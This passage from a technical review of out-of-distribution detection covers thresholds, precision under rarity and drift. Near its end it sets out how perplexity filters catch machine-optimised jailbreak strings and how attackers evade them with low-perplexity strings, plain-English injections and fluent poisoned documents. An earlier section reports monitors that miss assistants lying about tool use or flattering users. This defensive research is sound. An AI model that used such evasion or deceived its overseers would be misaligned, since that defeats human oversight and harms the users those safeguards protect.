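The two detectors perform almost equally with the largest model, which supports the paper's claim that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve. The claim that detection improves with scale holds for the assistant requests in CLINC150, but on the film-review sentences in SST, no Qwen3 model matched BERT's Mahalanobis score.

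The Qwen3 comparison doesn't include perplexity. Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 Small from scratch on in-distribution text and used its perplexity to get 0.917 on CLINC150 and 0.966 on SST. Their model is about one thirtieth the size of the largest Qwen3. The test sets may have differed, but a large model's embeddings don't clearly beat a small model's likelihood on these tasks.

Ding and colleagues showed with images that changing what the density model scores can remove a reversed ranking. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, as Glow had. When they trained one on embeddings from an image classifier instead, the ranking was correct.

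They then used varied photographs from ImageNet as ID data, with four OOD sets and three encoders trained without labels. The likelihood of the embeddings gave a mean AUROC of 0.638 with MAE, 0.872 with DINO and 0.932 with DINOv2. Distance to the nearest ID neighbours gave 0.666, 0.873 and 0.931 respectively. Changing the encoder affected the result far more than changing the detector. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, so its embeddings may keep much of the low-level detail that makes likelihood on pixels unreliable.

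### Screening prompts

Two recent studies use these methods to find harmful prompts or responses. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) model only safe text and treat everything unlike it as a threat. They embed each prompt with three sentence encoders. For each encoder, they compute four features from the prompt's nearest neighbours, such as whether the prompt is as close to a safe reference prompt as that reference prompt's own neighbours are. They then fit a density model or a one-class classifier to the twelve features of safe prompts, drawn from about 40,000 ordinary instructions.

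At a threshold that catches 95% of the offensive tweets in the OffensEval dataset, the one-class version flags 2.0% of safe prompts. The paper compares this with 75.2% for what it calls the best baseline, but it also reports 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. On a collection of news-site comments, Perspective API did slightly better than the new method, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

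The test design probably makes the task easier, because the safe examples are instructions to an assistant and the offensive ones are mostly social-media posts. A detector could separate them by genre without recognising harm. Results varied more when the harmful texts were also prompts. The one-class version had an AUROC of 0.958 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, but 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest. Relative Mahalanobis distance did worse on all three, with AUROCs between 0.357 and 0.373. Some of the new features also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so a prompt's score can change from one batch to another.

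Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, compare perplexity and Mahalanobis distance directly. They trained a safety classifier on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure for the test. The perplexity came from a model fine-tuned on whole safe conversations, and the distance came from the classifier's own final layer. They added a multiple of each OOD score to the classifier's score and set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the percentage flagged, using Gemma 2 9B:

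| Monitor | Jailbreaks | Sycophancy | Hidden tool use | Mean of seven failures | Harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 46.3 | 49.9 | 2.8 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| … with perplexity | 61.1 | 58.6 | 0.1 | 36.3 | 10.9 |
| … with Mahalanobis | 64.7 | 53.8 | 8.5 | 38.1 | 98.4 |
| … with both | 70.0 | 59.9 | 2.2 | 39.2 | 97.8 |

(The paper's own averages are higher, from 38.8 for the classifier to 45.7 with both scores, because they also include unsafe conversations like those in the training data.)

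Perplexity helped more with sycophancy, where flattering language makes many tokens surprising. When an assistant lied about its use of tools, only a few tokens were unusual, and averaging over the conversation hid them. Mahalanobis distance caught more of these cases, but still fewer than one in ten.

The distance also flagged nearly all harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data for the Gaussian cut this to 7.6% without lowering the detection of failures. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms, although they first have to notice them.

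### Computing cost and access

For an input score, most of the cost is running the model, not computing the distance. *AP-OOD* timed PEGASUS on a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each, using one A100 graphics card:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.5 ms |
| AP-OOD score | 6.6 ms |
| Processing the input | 28 ms |
| Generating the output | 35 s |

A detector that uses input embeddings can reject a text before the slow generation step, but output perplexity and output embeddings are available only after it. The perplexity of a prompt is also available early, because a left-to-right model can compute the probabilities of the prompt's tokens while it processes them. A separate language model trained on ID text requires an extra run per input. ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 ms to a run of Qwen3 4B. Ganguly and colleagues report that checking the output every 20 tokens slowed generation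 by up to 6%.

Distances need more ID text than the computing times suggest. PEGASUS embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has about a million entries, and it has no inverse unless the developer has more than 1,024 texts. The newsgroup topic from an earlier section, with 577 articles, would be too small. Barkley and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which makes it invertible but doesn't supply the missing information.

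The methods also differ in the access they need, since perplexity requires the probability of each token and the distances require the model's internal vectors. A company that offers its model only through a web service may provide neither for the user's input. A developer using the service can then run a separate open model, as Ganguly and colleagues do with their three encoders. This still shows how unusual a text is compared with the ID examples, but not how the hosted model represents it.

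## Setting a threshold and judging a detector for use

AUROC describes how well a score ranks inputs, but a detector in use has to accept or flag each one, so somebody must choose a threshold. A developer who has only in-distribution (ID) text can do this by deciding how many false alarms to accept. The detector compares the score S(x) of each new input with the scores of n held-out ID texts and computes

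p(x) = (1 + number of held-out texts that score at least S(x)) / (n + 1)

This number is called a conformal p-value. The detector flags x if p(x) is at most α, the accepted false alarm rate. This is the same threshold rule as in the section on length, but applied to all the held-out texts at once.

The rule keeps the false alarm rate at or below α only on average over all the held-out sets that a developer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this does little to protect a developer whose one set happens to be unlucky. With 199 texts and an α of 5%, the true false alarm rate will be between about 2.4% and 8.4% in 95% of cases, and it will stay the same for as long as the developer keeps the threshold.

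A stricter cut-off gives more protection. If the detector flags inputs with p(x) ≤ k/(n + 1), its true false alarm rate follows a known distribution:

false alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, search for the largest k that keeps the rate below α with a chosen confidence. For a rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, the cut-off for p(x) is 2.0% with 100 held-out texts, 3.0% with 199 and 4.1% with 1,000. They developed the procedure for image detectors, but it works for any score. A lower cut-off also catches fewer out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which is a good reason to hold out more text.

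Gangal and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the highest macro-F1 on a validation set. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of OOD inputs caught, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes. Computing it requires OOD examples, which on SNIPS came from the same held-out intents as the OOD requests in the test set. The paper's AUROCs don't depend on the threshold, but its F1 scores show what a developer could achieve with a labelled sample of the OOD requests the detector will face.

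### One detector, several error rates

Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.91. Here are four error rates for this one detector:

| Error rate | Value |
|---|---|
| ID texts flagged, when the detector catches 95% of OOD texts | 61% |
| OOD texts accepted, when the detector accepts 95% of ID texts | 25% |
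| Flags that are wrong at 95% recall, with equal numbers of ID and OOD texts | 39% |
| Flags that are wrong at 95% recall, with 1% OOD texts | 98% |

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports the error rate in the first row as FAR95. *AP-OOD* reports the one in the second row as FPR95. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable because they measure different errors at different thresholds.

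Gangal and colleagues define their error rate as the fraction of predicted OOD points that are ID. This definition matches the last two rows, but their figures make sense only as the first kind of error rate, as an earlier section explained.

This confusion also occurs outside research on text. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers on outlier detection cite one another while switching between the first two definitions without saying so.

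The second definition is more practical for developers because the threshold comes from ID text, so they can set it before deployment. The first requires OOD examples to find the point where recall reaches 95%. A FAR95 of 8.6% therefore shows that a good threshold exists, but a developer with only ID text can't find it.

AUROC can also be a poor guide to performance at a particular threshold. In the summarisation tests in *AP-OOD*, output perplexity had an AUROC of 0.417 with CNN and Daily Mail articles as OOD, which is worse than guessing. But when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID articles, perplexity rejected 22% of the OOD ones, while random flagging would reject 5%. The distance from an input's embedding to its nearest ID neighbours had a higher AUROC, 0.543, but rejected only 0.6% of the OOD articles at the same ID acceptance rate.

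### When OOD inputs are rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many OOD texts as ID texts, but a deployed system may see far fewer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the threshold catches 95 of them. The number of false alarms then depends on FAR95, for which *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives these values with perplexity as the score:

| ID → OOD | FAR95 | OOD caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
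|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → SST-2 | 3.1% | 95 | 307 | 24% |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 8.6% | 95 | 851 | 10% |
| IMDB → Yelp | 70.2% | 95 | 6,950 | 1.3% |

The first row shows the paper's best perplexity result on any pair of sentiment or inference datasets, and even there three in four flags are wrong. The detector in the last row is hardly better than flagging at random, which would be right 1% of the time.

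In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, the detector catches a share r of them and it flags a share f of ID inputs, then

precision = π r / [ π r + (1 − π) f ]

If 1% of inputs are OOD, at least half of a detector's flags will be right only if its false alarm rate f is no more than r/99, where r is its recall. A detector with 95% recall would need a false alarm rate below 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of detector. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents that have started to follow an attacker's instructions. When 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Another had an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238, but its threshold, also meant to catch 80% of attacks, caught only 68% in the test.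 Precision depended as much on which harmless cases the test included as on how rare the attacks were, because several detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones.

Nobody knows the exact share of OOD inputs, so a developer should calculate precision for a range of plausible values, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for defences against deceptive calls and messages. In the paper's example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks. If only 0.1% are attacks, the formula above gives a precision of 8.3%, although the defence and its AUROC are the same.

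Summaries based on precision, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, also change with the share of OOD inputs. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier work showing this dependence, which ROC summaries do not share. Gangal and colleagues are wrong to describe the area under the precision-recall curve as insensitive to class imbalance. A detector that flags at random has an area equal to the share of OOD inputs, so chance level is about 0.35 on the ROSTD test requests and 0.01 on traffic with 1% OOD.

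Whether 10% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. In the SST-2 example, each correct flag comes with about nine false alarms. That may be acceptable for an assistant that responds to a flag by asking "Did you mean an alarm?", but probably not for one that refuses the request. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of the cases.

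### Limiting the share of wrong flags

A team that reviews flagged texts by hand may care more about the share of wrong flags than about the share of ID texts flagged. Bates and colleagues show how to control the average of this share, called the false discovery rate, for a batch of inputs. The method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all m inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most

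k q / m

where q is the accepted share of wrong flags. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains the main complication, which is that the p-values aren't independent, because they all come from the same held-out texts. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works, again on average over held-out sets.

The method needs a lot of held-out text when OOD inputs are rare. To flag 95 of 10,000 inputs with at most 10% wrong flags, the 95th-smallest p-value must be 0.00095 or less. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so this takes at least 1,052 held-out texts. With 199 held-out texts, the procedure would flag nothing unless 500 or more inputs scored higher than every held-out text. It also needs the whole batch before it can flag any input, so it suits a daily review of logs better than live requests.

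### Tests before deployment

Performance on a single benchmark is little evidence of how a detector will handle the OOD texts it receives in use, because any test omits a large part of the plausible OOD inputs. *AP-OOD* lists this among its own limitations. A developer can at least test the known weaknesses of likelihood scores. The developer should run all the tests at the threshold chosen for deployment and measure the false alarm rate on a second set of held-out ID texts.

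The developer checks the effect of text length first because it can distort every later result. The developer compares the false alarm rate on short, medium and long ID texts, then repeats the detection test on length-matched texts, as described in the section on length.

To test the effect of repetition, the developer can take OOD texts that the detector catches, append a harmless phrase once, five times and twenty times, and see whether the detector still flags them. The score should not fall steadily as copies are added. The developer should also test templates, forms and lists separately, since they are predictable without repeating any phrase exactly.

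Texts from another website or genre are often easy to detect, so the tests should also include unseen classes from the system's own subject area. For an assistant, this means retraining the language model without one intent at a time and counting how many requests with that intent the detector catches. A harder test changes only a few words. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* used film reviews that annotators had edited as little as possible to reverse the opinion. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.535 on the edited reviews, compared with 0.637 for classifier confidence, so perplexity is unreliable for catching changes this small.

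A word-count classifier helps to interpret a poor result. The developer trains it on 80% of the labelled ID and OOD test texts and tests it on the rest, as that paper did. On the edited reviews, it reached only 0.775, so the two groups are hard to tell apart by their words. With *Slate* articles as ID and fiction as OOD, a perplexity threshold that caught 95% of the fiction also flagged 91% of the *Slate* articles. The word-count classifier flagged 32% of them while catching the same share of the fiction, so the texts differ in ways that perplexity misses.

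The classifier may also be worth deploying if the OOD examples resemble the OOD text it will encounter in use. Among the main detectors in the study of hijacked agents, only one, based on weighted word counts, kept its precision above 0.5 when attacks made up 2% of cases. But a near-perfect word-count result can have a trivial cause, such as a header or formatting mark that appears in only one dataset. The developer should check the words with the largest weights before trusting the result.

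### Drift after deployment

The false alarm rate holds only while ID inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the held-out texts. Inputs change as users learn new phrasings, the product gains features and the seasons affect what people ask about. The simplest thing to monitor is the share of inputs that the detector flags.

If the false alarm rate were exactly 5%, the number of flags from 10,000 ID requests a week would vary by chance between about 457 and 543. But a threshold set for a 5% target on 1,000 held-out texts could produce anything from about 370 to 640, because its true false alarm rate isn't exactly 5%. The first few weeks of use are therefore a better baseline than the target. A later jump shows that something has changed, but someone has to read a sample of the flagged requests to find out whether new OOD requests have arrived or ordinary users have changed their wording.

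Missed OOD inputs are much harder to monitor. In the SST-2 example, only five of the 9,054 unflagged inputs are OOD, so a random sample of 200 would probably contain none. New test requests written by people who know what the system can't do give a more useful estimate of the miss rate.

The developer can reset the threshold with recent requests, but some of those will be OOD. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that such contamination often makes a detector flag too few inputs. Suppose 30 of 1,000 recent requests are OOD and all of them have very high scores. A threshold that flags the top 50 then flags only 20 of the 970 ID requests, or 2.1% instead of 5%, and it will miss more OOD requests in future. If the OOD requests have low scores instead, as repetitive text may, the threshold flags 50 of the 970 ID requests, or 5.2%. Removing the obvious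 OOD requests by hand first makes the detector less likely to flag too few inputs. Removing everything the old detector flagged would also remove the highest-scoring ID requests and make the new threshold too low.

### Perplexity filters for hostile prompts

The tests so far assume that nobody chooses inputs to fool the detector. But attackers do send text to chatbots, and they generate some of it with programs that try many combinations of tokens until one makes the model ignore its rules. These strings often look like gibberish, so a language model assigns them very high perplexity.

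Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on prompts that ended in machine-optimised strings. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary English. In tests with five chatbots, at most 1% of the machine-optimised prompts got through. This threshold also lets through every harmful request in AdvBench, because the filter detects unusual text rather than harmful intent.

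It also flagged many innocent prompts. On a set of ordinary instructions, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model, and averaged 6.3%. A version that looked for high perplexity in any window of ten tokens averaged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too high for a filter that discards prompts, and suggested passing suspicious ones to other defences instead. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, also cites work that found high false alarm rates when perplexity was the only filter. Part of the problem in this test is that the researchers based the threshold on harmful prompts, so nothing limited the false alarms on ordinary ones.

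In a later test at Google DeepMind, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set the false alarm rate first and used harmless emails to choose the threshold. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes the test, which used emails containing hidden instructions for an AI assistant. In three set-ups, the filter caught 68%, 75% and 90% of the emails with machine-optimised strings, with false alarm rates of 1%, 0% and 0.56% respectively. When it scored windows of 20 tokens, it caught 81% with no false alarms and 90.5% with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

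These are good results, but if attacks are rare, most flags will still be false alarms. If one email in 10,000 contained such a string, and a filter caught 90% of those emails while wrongly flagging 0.56% of the rest, only 1.6% of the flagged emails would contain one. Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a threshold that suits personal email may fail on a programmer's inbox.

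An attacker who knows about the filter can search for strings with lower perplexity. When Jain and colleagues made the search program do this, its strings could get past the filter for whole prompts, but the attack lost most of its effect. That result depends on the search methods of 2023. An attacker can also write an instruction in plain English without a search program. Such an instruction is about as predictable as the rest of an email, and Shi and colleagues found that their filter did poorly on attacks that people can read.

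Fluent attacks can even have lower perplexity than genuine text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity as a way to detect documents that an attacker plants in a collection to worsen the answers of a chatbot that searches it. The AUROC was 0.548 and 0.760 on two general-knowledge collections and 0.197 on a financial one, where the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the genuine ones.

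Reversing the threshold would reject the most fluent genuine documents. A two-sided test wouldn't help either, because the perplexity of the genuine financial texts has a standard deviation of 13.9, and the typical planted document is less than one standard deviation from their average.
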